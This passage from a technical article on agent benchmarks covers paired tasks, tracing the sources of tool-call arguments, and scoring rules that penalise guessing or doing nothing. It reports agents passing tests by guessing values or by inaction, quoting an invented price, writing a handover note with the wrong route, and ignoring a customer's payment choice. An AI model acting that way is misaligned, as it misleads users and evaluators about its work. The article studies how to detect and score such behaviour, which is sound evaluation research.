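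The tools also mustn't enforce the rule being tested. Suppose the airline's tool rejected any change to a basic economy ticket. An agent could then try the change on every ticket without reading the fare. The economy ticket would change and the basic economy ticket wouldn't, so the agent would pass both versions. The pair works in τ-bench only because the tool allows the forbidden change.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NFTBench*, have an automatic way to catch such pairs. Their benchmark covers NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns a unique item. In one pair, the user wants to transfer a token to Bob but keep the 50 USDC, a digital currency, in an account attached to it. Whoever owns the token controls the account, so the agent has to withdraw the money before the transfer. In the other version the account is locked and the agent should stop. A pair like this has to pass three checks:

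- The two starting states differ only in the fact that the builder meant to change.
- The reference solution for each version fails on the other version.
- Running both reference solutions one after the other, in either order, fails on at least one version.

The second check would reject the airline pair that uses the stricter tool, because the solution for the economy ticket would pass both versions. The third check catches a script that tries both solutions in turn. These checks cover only shortcuts built from the reference solutions, so they could miss a cleverer one.

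Wang and colleagues then counted how often an agent succeeded on both sides:

paired success = pairs with both versions passed ÷ all pairs

Scores across 15 models ranged from 1 to 42 of 45 pairs. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, responded to the changed fact nearly every time, so the low scores aren't simply due to impossible tasks.

An agent can fail a pair without guessing, because it can look up the right fact and then make an unrelated mistake. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent correctly held back in the pairs where it had succeeded at acting. This measure separates restraint from general ability, though an agent may still fail for reasons other than skipping the lookup.

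Pairs also help guard against memorised answers. The two versions of each *ParanoiaEval* task use the same code repository, so remembering that repository can't by itself make an agent behave differently in the two. But if both versions are public, a model could in principle memorise both. CogArena reduces this risk by generating new material for each session from a random seed, a number that can be reused to recreate the same material. A builder could also use a seed to choose Mia's Seattle reservation, as long as the answer key changed with it.

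### Repairing the tasks that fail

If agents can guess a value, the builder can replace it with a long random code, since a station called "X7Q2M9" is harder to guess than one called "BOND-1". But this doesn't help when the agent can see the possible values. Mia's reservation numbers are already random, and an agent can still copy one from her profile.

Adding candidates makes a lucky guess less likely only if the agent might choose them. In the MultiVerse task where agents chose the playlist whose name sounded like house music, adding 50 classical playlists would have changed little. A second playlist with a similar name would have been a much better distractor, because choosing by name would no longer lead to a single answer. Similarly, the builder could give both support tickets the same update time.

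MultiVerse made its tasks harder to search by leaving unneeded services connected, and agents typically had about 150 tools to choose from. This tests whether an agent can find the right app, but once the agent is there, the choice between two tickets is just as easy to guess.

The simplest fix for tasks where nothing should change is to require an explicit ending. In NFTBench, the agent must declare that it has finished, declare that the task is infeasible, or ask a question, so an empty reply always fails. The main score also groups tasks by which of these three endings is correct and weights the groups equally, so an agent that always ends the same way can get at most a third of the marks. AgentAbstain also gives no credit to an agent that stops without refusing or asking.

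Requiring an explicit ending doesn't stop a script that declares every task infeasible. Such a script could still pass a single infeasible task in NFTBench, because the automatic check doesn't grade the explanation. The reply should therefore include a fact that the agent could only have found by looking. For example, if Mia wants to change a basic economy ticket, the price she paid would be much harder to guess than the fare type, which an agent could guess from the refusal.

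The builder could instead require the agent to look up the price, provided the decision depends on it. But if the agent does so only because the benchmark requires it, the task becomes a little less like real customer service.

Repairs can introduce new errors, so the builder should rerun the reference solutions after each repair, along with some other correct answers. The MultiVerse researchers found that their checks had wrongly rejected about 2.1% of attempts in an early evaluation. In one task, a check rejected a message postponing a software release because it contained the words "deploy tonight". They loosened checks like this one and replayed the reference solutions to make sure those still passed.

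Making values harder to guess can also make a benchmark less realistic. People give their playlists descriptive names, and they often want the obvious one. If the obvious choice were always wrong, the benchmark would favour agents that ask about everything. A builder can keep some tasks where the request and the apps together point to one answer, and expect the agent to complete those without asking. In tasks where only the user knows the answer, the obvious choice should be right in one version of the task and wrong in the other.

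## How can a run record show that a value was guessed?

A run record shows what an agent had read before each call, so an evaluator can take each value that a pass depended on and look for its source. An argument is *grounded* if its value comes from the user, the instructions or a tool output, or follows from them. Tracing values needs no changes to the benchmark, so it also works on existing runs.

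### Tracing each argument

An evaluator can trace the arguments in six steps:

1. Find the calls that decided the pass. These are usually the calls that wrote the part of the database that the check compared, leaving out any writes that the agent later reversed. If the answer key lists a required string, the matching text in the agent's reply needs a source too.
2. List the arguments of those calls, and split compound ones, such as a list of flights, into single values.
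3. Set aside text that the agent was meant to compose, such as the body of a message.
4. For each remaining value, search the instructions, user messages and tool outputs that the agent had received before it made the call.
5. If the value isn't there, look for a way to derive it, such as adding two prices or converting "tomorrow" into a date.
6. Label any value that still has no source as unsupported.

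Suppose Mia Li writes that she is flying from Denver to Seattle on 20 May. She asks the agent to move her to the last flight on the following day and to charge her Visa card. The agent fetches her profile, searches for flights on 21 May, lists the details, gets a yes and makes the change. It never opens a reservation. The call has four arguments:

| Argument | Value | What the agent had read | Label |
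|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024-05-21 | Mia's message gives the day, and the instructions give the current year | Derived |
| Flight | HAT271 | The search results list it as the last departure that day | Grounded |
| Payment method | credit_card_4421 | Her profile lists one Visa card, with this number | Grounded |
| Reservation | AIXC49 | Her profile lists it with two other reservations and gives no routes | Unsupported |

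A simple text search would get two of these wrong. It would flag the date as a guess because nobody wrote "2024-05-21", and it would accept the reservation because AIXC49 is in the profile. The evaluator has to check whether the record supports the value for this particular purpose. One way is to look for other values that fit equally well. Only one card fits what Mia said, but reservations NO6JO3 and HKEG34 fit everything the agent had read as well as AIXC49 did.

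The evaluator should judge a value by what the agent knew when it made the write. If the agent had opened AIXC49 on a guess and found the Seattle trip, it would have had evidence for the number before it changed the flight.

The agent's own words don't count as a source. If it asks "Shall I change AIXC49?" and Mia says yes, the number is in the conversation only because the agent put it there. Tools can also repeat what an agent sent them, as AgentDojo's car rental tool does with the end time, so the evaluator has to find where a value first appeared.

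An agent passed by guessing only if the pass depended on an unsupported value. The evaluator can check this by replaying the run with another candidate value. With NO6JO3, the database comparison would fail, so Mia's agent passed by guessing. In the *MultiVerse* bakery task, the check accepted both "YES" and "PENDING" for the deposit, so a pass there didn't depend on which of the two the agent used.

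### A formal version, and a set of source tags

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, give a formal version of this test. Provenance analysis is the study of where a piece of data came from and how it was produced. Their condition on a call's arguments has two parts:

CanAddress(*d*, *a*, *s*), and for every (*p*, *v*) in *a* there is an *e* in *E*(*q*, *h*) such that DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*)

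*a* is the set of arguments, *d* is the tool's documentation and *s* is the step the agent is trying to complete. *E*(*q*, *h*) is the set of facts in the user's request *q* and in the history *h* of earlier calls and their outputs. The call has to suit the step, and each value *v* of a parameter *p* has to follow from some evidence *e*. The value doesn't have to match the evidence exactly. For example, if a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the agent can derive a payment of $1,700.

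The condition covers only *derivable* parameters, such as the recipient of an email. *Generative* parameters, such as the body, are exempt because the agent is supposed to write them. This exemption is sensible, but an email body can contain an invented price or meeting time. She and colleagues acknowledge that generated text needs a different kind of check. An evaluator can exempt the wording and still trace the facts in it to their sources.

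Whether AIXC49 meets this condition depends on how strictly one reads "derived from". The agent's choice fails a second condition in the same framework, which requires that no different call be equally well supported for the same step, because changing NO6JO3 would be equally well supported. To test the second condition, an LLM looks for possible actions without seeing the one the agent proposed, which makes it less likely to rationalise the agent's choice.

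She and colleagues built these conditions into ProvenanceGuard, a system that checks tool calls before they run and blocks those without support. It checks only calls to tools that change something, since a mistaken lookup usually does little harm. They tested it with eleven LLMs as the checker. On 148 runs with a misaligned action, mostly caused by unclear requests, it missed 2.1% on average. On 62 runs from WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks with a wider mix of errors, it missed 18.7%.

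ProvenanceGuard also intervened in 13.0% of 326 WorkBench runs whose actions had matched the expected solution. Not all of these passes were necessarily guessed, since some of the requests may have been unclear. False alarms alone could also explain the 13.0%, because the system intervened in 14.5% of 34 runs that human annotators had judged aligned. In a live system, a false alarm means the user is asked an unnecessary question, but if interventions were used for scoring, an agent would lose a pass it had earned.

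Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, label the source of every argument for a different purpose, which is to generate training conversations for agents that use tools. Their system has five tags:

| Tag | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Initial state | The environment as it was at the start, through the user's message or a lookup in the same turn |
| Previous output | Something a tool returned in an earlier turn |
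| Previous user message | Something the user said in an earlier turn |
| Self-created | A new value that the user supplies in the current turn |
| Fallback | A replacement, used because the planned source wasn't available |

SAP plans and runs the tool calls first, then writes user messages that contain the values those calls need. Every value therefore has a declared source by design, and "self-created" doesn't mean that the agent invented the value. An evaluator starts with a finished conversation and has to trace each value back to its source, but some values may have none. Before an evaluator could use SAP's five tags for scoring, they would need a sixth, "unsupported", for those values.

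Tian and colleagues also measure how far a value travels:

chain length = turn in which the agent uses the value − turn in which the value first appeared

If Mia names her card in turn 1 and the agent charges it in turn 3, the chain length is 2. A tracer that searched only the latest turn would wrongly label the card unsupported.

### Scores that include the record

Cao and colleagues, whose "corrupt success" rates on τ-bench ran from 27 to 78%, calculated those rates with a method they call procedure-aware evaluation. An LLM judge, GPT-5, reads the policy, information about the correct solution and the full transcript. It then gives the run a 0 or 1 on each of six questions:

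- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did the data it gave the customer match the tool outputs?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

The new score is a product, so a single 0 cancels the pass:

gated success = task success × the six values

| Agent | Retail: original | Retail: gated | Airline: original | Airline: gated |
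|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Mistral beats Kimi on the original retail score but loses to it on the gated one. The difference between the two scores doesn't measure guessing, because none of the six questions covers whether the agent had a source for the values in its calls. In GPT-5's corrupt airline passes, 35.1% of the errors were actions that broke the policy, 29.7% were false statements about the policy, and only 5.4% were false data. An agent that picked Mia's reservation at random could still pass under the gated score if it was otherwise polite, accurate and followed the rules.

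The researchers read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged and confirmed between 93.8 and 95.2% of them, depending on the agent. The judge was therefore seldom wrong when it flagged a pass, but the review doesn't show how many corrupt passes it missed.

One of the flagged runs resembles Mia's case. A customer asked to cancel his flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia, and his profile listed five reservations. Kimi opened three of them, stopped at one from Newark to Orlando, and transferred him to a human with a note describing that booking as the Philadelphia trip. The run passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. Tracing database writes would not reveal the guess, because the run made none. Comparing the note with the tool output would, because the note gives the wrong route for the reservation number.

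GroundEval starts from the evidence instead of the value. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, describes a system that lists the documents an agent has to check, then searches the log of tool calls to see whether it fetched them. This resembles the lists of required facts in *EVIDENT*, but fixed rules do the scoring instead of an LLM judge. The same log therefore always gets the same score. Software drafts the requirements by watching an agent work, and a person corrects them before anyone uses them for scoring. The score is:

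score = (*w*ₐ × answer + *w*ₜ × path) × (1 − *v*)²

The path score measures whether the agent used a valid route to the evidence. The weights *w*ₐ and *w*ₜ add up to 1, and *v* is the fraction of the agent's tool calls that broke rules about access or dates. If half of its calls broke them, the agent would keep a quarter of its score.

Flynt tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 96 questions about a simulated company, both with access to the company's documents and without it.

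| What the question asks | Weights: answer, path | Answer score without documents | Answer score with documents | Path score with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something happened | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.487 | 0.359 | 0.421 |
| Whether an employee could have known something | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.637 |
| Whether one event depended on another | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.220 | 0.063 | 0.357 |

The model gave better answers without the documents on two of the three kinds of question, so a benchmark that scored only answers would have scored it higher without them on those questions. On questions about whether something happened, its answers scored 0.487 without the documents, which is about what a coin toss would score. Flynt doesn't give the model a path score when it has no documents. If that score were zero, the model would get 0.3 × 0.487, or about 0.15, on these questions, compared with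 0.40 when it had the documents.

In one case, the agent was asked whether an employee called Jamie had been involved in creating a wiki page on a certain date. The agent answered that no such page existed, but one did, and the agent had never opened it. Two LLM judges, Kimi K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave the response 0.9 and 0.85. GroundEval gave it 0 for the answer and 0.19 overall. The judges had seen only the question and the response, so the comparison is a good argument against grading from prose alone, but it isn't evidence that a judge with the log and the correct answer would have made the same mistake.

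### Which lucky passes are guesses?

*AgentLens* classed 122 of 1,136 passing coding runs as "Lucky Passes" without tracing any values. It labels each step of a run as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping, then compares the run with a map of steps built from other passing runs on the same task. About 65% of the quality score depends on how closely the run resembles that map, another 25% on whether the agent moved forward in an orderly way, and the remaining 10% on passing. A passing run that scores below 47 out of 100 is classed as "lucky".

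The lucky runs fall into five categories, and most of them aren't guesses:

| Category | Runs | What the agent did | Is it a guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | Made a fix within eight steps and didn't test it | Possibly |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Repeated or cycled through attempts until one worked | Mostly poor process |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Made a partial fix that the tests accepted | No, the tests are too weak |
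| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched for a long time without focus | No, only poor process |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | Fixed the bug in an unusual way | No, and arguably not a fault |

The clearest candidates for guesses are the 19 unverified fixes, which make up 1.7% of the passing runs. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of them. Even these may not be guesses, because an agent that reads a faulty function and sees the bug has worked out its fix, even if it never runs a test. Repeated attempts also differ from a lucky guess if the agent learns something from each error message, but the last attempt would be a guess if the agent submitted it without knowing whether it worked.

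Automatic rules assigned the categories, and nobody labelled the runs by hand. A run classed as a partial fix may therefore be a complete fix that looks different from other complete fixes.

This method also misses guesses that most passing agents share. If they all guess the same value, that guess becomes part of the map, and a new run that makes it looks normal. Comparing the *MultiVerse* runs that closed the same support ticket would have revealed nothing wrong.

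### Why audits of verdicts miss guesses

Experts can also test a benchmark by reading runs and deciding whether the check gave the right verdict. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the full records for 496 tasks, which took about 11 minutes per task. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Disagreements | Share |
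|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, version 4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The audit gives the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench. Of those 11 disagreements, eight were false failures, where the agent had succeeded but the check failed it, and three were false passes. The audit doesn't break down the other 81 this way, so readers can't work out from the 18.5% how much the errors raised or lowered scores overall.

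In one false failure, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what her other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the key required "1628", which included the cancelled trips. The audit lists this flight task under retail, so its labels may not be exact. In one false pass, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the unchanged database matched the key.

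These experts could find a no-action pass like that one because the customer didn't get what she wanted. They would probably have missed a guessed pass, because they were judging whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, and a correct guess achieves it. Mia is on the flight she asked for, so an expert would agree with the check. The 404 verdicts that the experts accepted may include guessed passes. To find them, the experts would also have to ask how the agent knew which reservation to change.

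An audit of only failed runs can't find guessed passes. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. The agent had succeeded in 16 of those runs, and the task was broken in the other 7. They point out that their sample can't be used to estimate false passes, since it contains no passes.

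Correcting only the failures can also make a score less accurate. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but 4 of its failures were graded incorrectly and 6 of its passes were guesses. Auditing only the failures would raise the score from 60% to 64%, while auditing the passes as well would lower it to 58%.

To find guessed passes, an evaluator has to read a sample of passes. If a random sample of *n* passes contains no guesses, the highest rate *g* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is given by:

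(1 − *g*)^*n* = 0.05

For 100 passes, *g* is about 3%. Reading all 100 would take about 18 hours at 11 minutes each. The sample should cover many tasks, because guesses can cluster in a few tasks, as they did in *MultiVerse*. A program can reduce the work by filtering out values that plainly have one source, so people only have to read the cases with several possible sources or none.

### How tracing goes wrong

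**A value can be in the log by coincidence.** Short values are the main problem. If an agent invents a two-digit number and the log contains 45 of the 90 possible ones, a text search will find a "source" half the time. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, distinguishes between what influenced an action and what supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory may cause a payment without justifying it. The survey therefore treats a link based only on the flow of content as "candidate" support, which someone still has to confirm. None of the benchmarks it catalogues evaluates the whole chain from source to action.

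**The model may rightly know the value already.** If Mia says "Seattle" and the tool needs the airport code, SEA, the code counts as derived even if nothing in the record links the two, because it follows from what she said and a stable public fact. One test is whether the value would be the same for any customer who made the same request, which rules out facts about Mia herself, such as her reservation number.

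A tracer can miss a valid derivation, such as when an agent converts a currency, subtracts a discount, or chooses the only option left after ruling out the others. A tracer that allows more kinds of derivation misses fewer of these but matches more invented values by coincidence. A log with 20 prices contains 190 pairs, so an invented total has a fair chance of equalling the sum of some pair. The evaluator should accept a sum only if adding those prices makes sense for this argument.

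**Some evidence may be missing from the record.** Flynt notes that GroundEval has no access to information that a developer put in the prompt instead of letting the agent fetch it. An evaluator without the full prompt could label a value as unsupported even though the prompt supplied it. If the record is incomplete, "unclear" is a better label than "guessed". Dong and colleagues labeled 5 of their 150 runs "unclear".

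A value can be grounded even if the user never approved it. In one of the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer told the agent, Kimi, to put a refund on a travel certificate. The tool rejected the certificate, and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The gift card was the only other payment method in his profile, so the agent could derive it by elimination, and it matched the answer key. Tracing would correctly find no guess, although the agent ignored the customer's instructions, so consent has to be checked separately.

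The opposite can happen when the agent guesses in a message instead of a tool call. Mistral told another customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69 without looking up the price. He agreed, and the tool charged him $209. The final database was correct and the run passed. To find the invented price, the evaluator would also have to trace the figures in the agent's messages, at least those the customer agreed to.

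Even with a complete record, careful readers will disagree about some cases, and they seem to agree more easily that something went wrong than on what it was. Two ProvenanceGuard researchers labelled 188 runs for whether they contained a misaligned action and where it began, and their labels differed on only 8. The two LLM reviewers in *MultiVerse* differed much more often on where a value came from. The two LLM readers in Dong and colleagues' study differed on the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 runs.

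Written definitions of the labels help when reading run records, especially if the reader is an LLM. LiveMCPBench has an LLM write new grading criteria for each task on every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same set-up 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the agent, whose behaviour also varied between runs. An evaluator can separate variation in labelling from variation in the agent by keeping the definitions fixed and labelling the same records several times.

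Rereading the run record won't settle some disagreements about how an agent chose a value. For example, one reader may think the agent inferred the right playlist from its name while another thinks it picked a favourite, and the record may fit both accounts. The evaluator can then rerun the task with different names and see whether the choice changes.

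## How should scores be changed so that guessing and inaction earn no undeserved credit?

Once an evaluator has found passes that came from guessing or doing nothing, someone has to decide how many points they should earn. The usual rule gives one point for a pass and none for anything else, which often rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose an agent thinks a value is right with probability *p*. Acting on it earns *p* points on average, while stopping and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so any guess with some chance of being right beats stopping. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any belief a model could hold about the answer. The result also applies to models that can search, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for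 "I don't know", including SWE-bench, where a wrong patch and an honest statement of uncertainty both score zero.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, call the incentive to go ahead without justification "compliance bias". They argue that it starts in training, where human raters tend to prefer confident answers, and that benchmarks then reinforce it. Companies add to it by tracking completion rates and the number of turns per task, which penalize an agent for asking questions, even necessary ones. The evidence is strongest for benchmarks, because anyone can read their scoring rules. For training, it comes mostly from research on chatbots that agree with users too readily.

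Pass-or-fail scoring can reward either guessing or inaction, depending on the mix of tasks. Suppose 38% of a benchmark's tasks need no change, and an agent doesn't check which tasks these are. If it always stops, it scores 38%. If it always makes a change, and the change is right with probability *q* on the other tasks, it scores 62% × *q*, which is higher only if *q* is above 61%. An agent that picked one of Mia Li's three reservations at random would be right a third of the time, so at that rate it would score higher by stopping on every task. An agent that reliably looks things up would outscore both the guesser and the one that always stops, so these incentives matter most where looking things up is slow, difficult or impossible.

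### Charging for wrong answers

A penalty can remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, stopping earns 0 and a wrong result costs *L* points. The average score from acting is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make guessing pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solve for *L*:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

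The penalty must be 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) With a penalty of 1, picking one of Mia's reservations at random earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so the agent would do better to stop.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), tested how scoring rules change the measured effect of a simple safeguard. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, without being told how wrong answers would count. With the safeguard on, a model gave no answer if it judged its two attempts inconsistent. The safeguard lowered all four models' accuracy. Grok 4's, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.36. When scores included a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four,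 and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.21. The safeguard removed most of Grok 4's errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

Both versions of the paper recommend stating the penalty in the instructions, as many exams do, so that a model can adjust to the stakes and no one can object later that the rule was hidden. But when the instructions set confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models were so overconfident that they would have scored higher by never answering. The *Nature* version acknowledges that unstated rules are closer to real use, since people rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be.

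Stating several different penalties also matters if developers train on the score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one confidence threshold for answering. No single threshold suits every task, because acting at 50% confidence would be reckless for a bank transfer and requiring 90% would be tiresome when choosing music.

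Penalties have two limits for agents. First, they can stop guessing from raising the score on average, but a lucky guess still earns a full point. Second, a uniform penalty treats all wrong results as equally bad, although an agent that leaves a booking half finished has usually done less harm than one that cancels the wrong trip. A benchmark should therefore deduct points for wrong changes rather than for every failure, and deduct more for changes that the user can't undo.

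### When the agent can ask

The penalty also puts numbers on the earlier rule for asking, which compares the chance and cost of a wrong value with the cost of a question. A wrong result scores 1 + *L* points less than a right one. If a question costs *c* points and the reply settles the matter, the agent should ask when:

(1 − *p*) × (1 + *L*) > *c*

If asking a question deducts 0.1 points and wrong results carry no penalty, the agent should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. With a penalty of 3 points, it should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure. The same formula applies to lookups. Looking up a reservation barely burdens the user, so *c* is close to 0 and the agent should check unless it is practically certain.

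Real replies don't always settle the matter. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general rule from decision theory. The agent estimates how well its best action would turn out now, and how well its best action would turn out after each possible reply:

value of a question = expected result after the reply − expected result of acting now

Under this rule, the model asks a question only if the value of asking exceeds the cost. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. It relies on the model's own probability estimates, so an overconfident model would still ask too few questions.

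The rule also identifies worthless questions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no information value if no reply could change what the agent believes, what it may do or which action is best. If Mia has already named her card, asking for it again only wastes her time.

An evaluator still has to choose *c*, and any choice is partly arbitrary. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes messages by length in one of its tests. The penalty is zero up to a word limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. It accounts for the user's effort in reading and typing, but not for the interruption.

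### Subtracting what chance or inaction would score

Exam boards have long corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. With *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *k* options per question, the corrected score is:

*R* − *W*/(*k* − 1)

Someone who guesses blindly among *k* options gets, on average, one answer right for every *k* − 1 wrong, so subtracting 1/(*k* − 1) point for each wrong answer brings their expected score to zero. This correction is the penalty formula with the threshold set at 1/*k*. On 100 moderation cases with four possible verdicts, an agent with 55 right and 45 wrong would score 55 − 45/3 = 40.

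The correction works only against blind guessing. If an agent can rule out one of Mia's three reservations, a guess between the other two earns 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4 on average. The correction also requires a known number of options. The *MultiVerse* playlist task had ten playlists, but every agent that passed without asking picked the same one, so deducting 1/9 of a point per wrong answer would barely have lowered their scores.

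The second correction subtracts the floor *b* from the score *S* and stretches what remains:

(*S* − *b*)/(1 − *b*)

A score at the floor now becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. On the original τ-bench airline tasks, where the floor was 38%, GPT-4o's 35% becomes about −5%. If the agent answers every question and each has *k* options, subtracting a floor of 1/*k* gives the same result as the exam correction.

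Some recent agent benchmarks correct for the score an agent can earn by doing nothing. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gives agents millions of similar small jobs, such as judging whether documents are machine-written, and a budget too small to run a large model on each one. If an agent submits nothing, the benchmark fills in uninformative answers, which earn 0.5 on the document task. GPT 5.6 Sol scored exactly 0.500 on that task. Its raw scores on the three tasks average 0.29, but only 0.06 after subtracting the scores that the filled-in answers would earn.

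*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as a genuine attempt only if it beats a trivial score by a set margin. In one task, agents had to estimate the redshifts of 20 galaxies from images. Of the runs that submitted an answer, 53.8% failed to beat the trivial score by the required margin. On a multiple-choice astronomy test, where the trivial score was 25%, only 4.7% failed.

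The same study shows how much the choice of floor can affect a score. It mainly measures how much of the gap between the language model working alone and a specialist program an agent closes. On the galaxy task, the model alone scored −2.701 and the specialist 0.753. The agents averaged −0.109, which is worse than the trivial score of 0, yet they closed 75% of the gap. That figure correctly reflects their improvement on a very poor starting point, but a reader could easily take it to mean that they did the task well.

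### Two agents with the same total

Subtracting a floor can't repair every score. Take an invented benchmark of 100 tasks, where 62 need a change to the database and 38 need none:

| Agent | Passed, change needed | Passed, no change needed | Total | Total after subtracting the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-action agent | 0 of 62 | 38 of 38 | 38% | 0% |
| Agent A | 22 of 62 | 38 of 38 | 60% | 35% |
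| Agent B | 35 of 62 | 25 of 38 | 60% | 35% |

Agents A and B have the same total, so subtracting the same floor from both leaves them equal. The calculation doesn't take into account which tasks each agent passed, so it can't distinguish between them.

Separate scores for tasks that require a database change and tasks that don't can show how two agents differ. Agent A completes 35% of the changes that customers need, and agent B completes 56%. On the other tasks, A always leaves the database alone, while B wrongly changes it about a third of the time. A company worried about missed sales might prefer B, and one worried about wrongful refunds might prefer A. Averaging each agent's two success rates would hide this difference again and put A ahead, 68% to 61%, only because each type of task would then count for half.

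A's perfect record on the 38 tasks still doesn't show whether it checked the bookings before refusing. To find out, the evaluator can count a pass only if the agent also met an evidence condition, as *EVIDENT* does for answers from websites:

supported score = passes that meet the evidence condition ÷ all tasks

For a change, the condition could be that the run record contains a source for every value the pass depended on. For a refusal, it could be that the agent read whatever the decision depended on. Suppose all 22 of A's changes meet the condition, but only 10 of its 38 refusals do. A's supported score is then 32%. If 33 of B's changes and 24 of its refusals meet the condition, B's supported score is 57%. If A had read the right booking before all 38 refusals, it would have kept its 60% and scored higher than B.

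An evaluator who uses this condition shouldn't subtract the floor as well. The no-action agent has no supported passes when every refusal needs a lookup, so its supported score is already 0. Subtracting another 38 points would penalize B for refusals it had justified.

An evidence condition can be too strict, so publishing both the raw and supported scores is safer than publishing only the supported score.

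### What repeated runs remove

Requiring an agent to pass every one of several runs, as pass^k does, removes most of the credit for random guessing but not the credit for a fixed default. An agent that picks at random between two candidates passes one run half the time, but passes all four runs only (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 of the time. An agent with a fixed default that is right on half of such tasks still passes half of them, however many runs are required.

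The experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* suggests how common such repeated mistakes are. Subtracting the published penalised scores from the accuracies gives the share of wrong answers. The four models got 28–47% of the questions wrong without the safeguard, and 9–20% wrong when they withheld answers on which their two attempts disagreed. About a third of the errors remained for three models, and about two-thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these may be false facts that the models had learned rather than guesses, but the second attempt didn't expose them either way.

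Requiring an agent to pass every repeated run also lowers the scores of competent agents, but not the score of an agent that does nothing. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each run of every task passes four in a row only 41% of the time. If 38 of the 100 tasks need no change, an empty reply still scores 38%, only three points lower. An evaluator who reports results over four runs should therefore also report the floor over four runs.

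Repeated runs are more useful for measuring how much a score varies. Wiedmann and colleagues found that in 42% of their configurations, rerunning an agent with the same settings changed whether it finished at all. They concluded that comparing configurations reliably takes about five runs of each.

### When stopping deserves credit

If a benchmark penalises wrong actions, it also has to recognise when stopping is right. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose three grounds for what they call informed abstention, where an agent pauses before a tool call, says what is missing and tries to resolve it:

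| Ground | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap: the call lacks a required value | "Give Sarah a $500 bonus", when two employees are called Sarah | Ask for the missing value |
| Verification gap: the agent can't confirm something its next step depends on | It restarted a server but can't tell whether the server is running | Make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that fails |
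| Authority gap: the next step makes a commitment that the user hasn't explicitly approved | A request to delete a database | State the consequences and ask for approval |

These grounds describe the situation rather than the model's confidence, so they are easier to score. For example, an evaluator can check whether two employees are called Sarah.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on 144 simulated requests about staff records and computer servers. The agent was supposed to hold back on 120 of them and carry out the other 24, which were authorised. They ran seven models under three set-ups. In the first, the models were told to be efficient and not to delay. In the second, they were told to avoid guessing and to confirm sensitive operations. The third added a checkpoint, a program outside the model that intercepts each tool call and blocks it if a required value or approval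 is missing.

Each cell gives the share of risky requests on which the agent held back, then the share of authorised tasks it carried out:

| Model | No policy | Instruction only | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 79.2% | 83.3%, 4.2% | 90.0%, 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3%, 70.8% | 77.5%, 79.2% | 90.0%, 83.3% |
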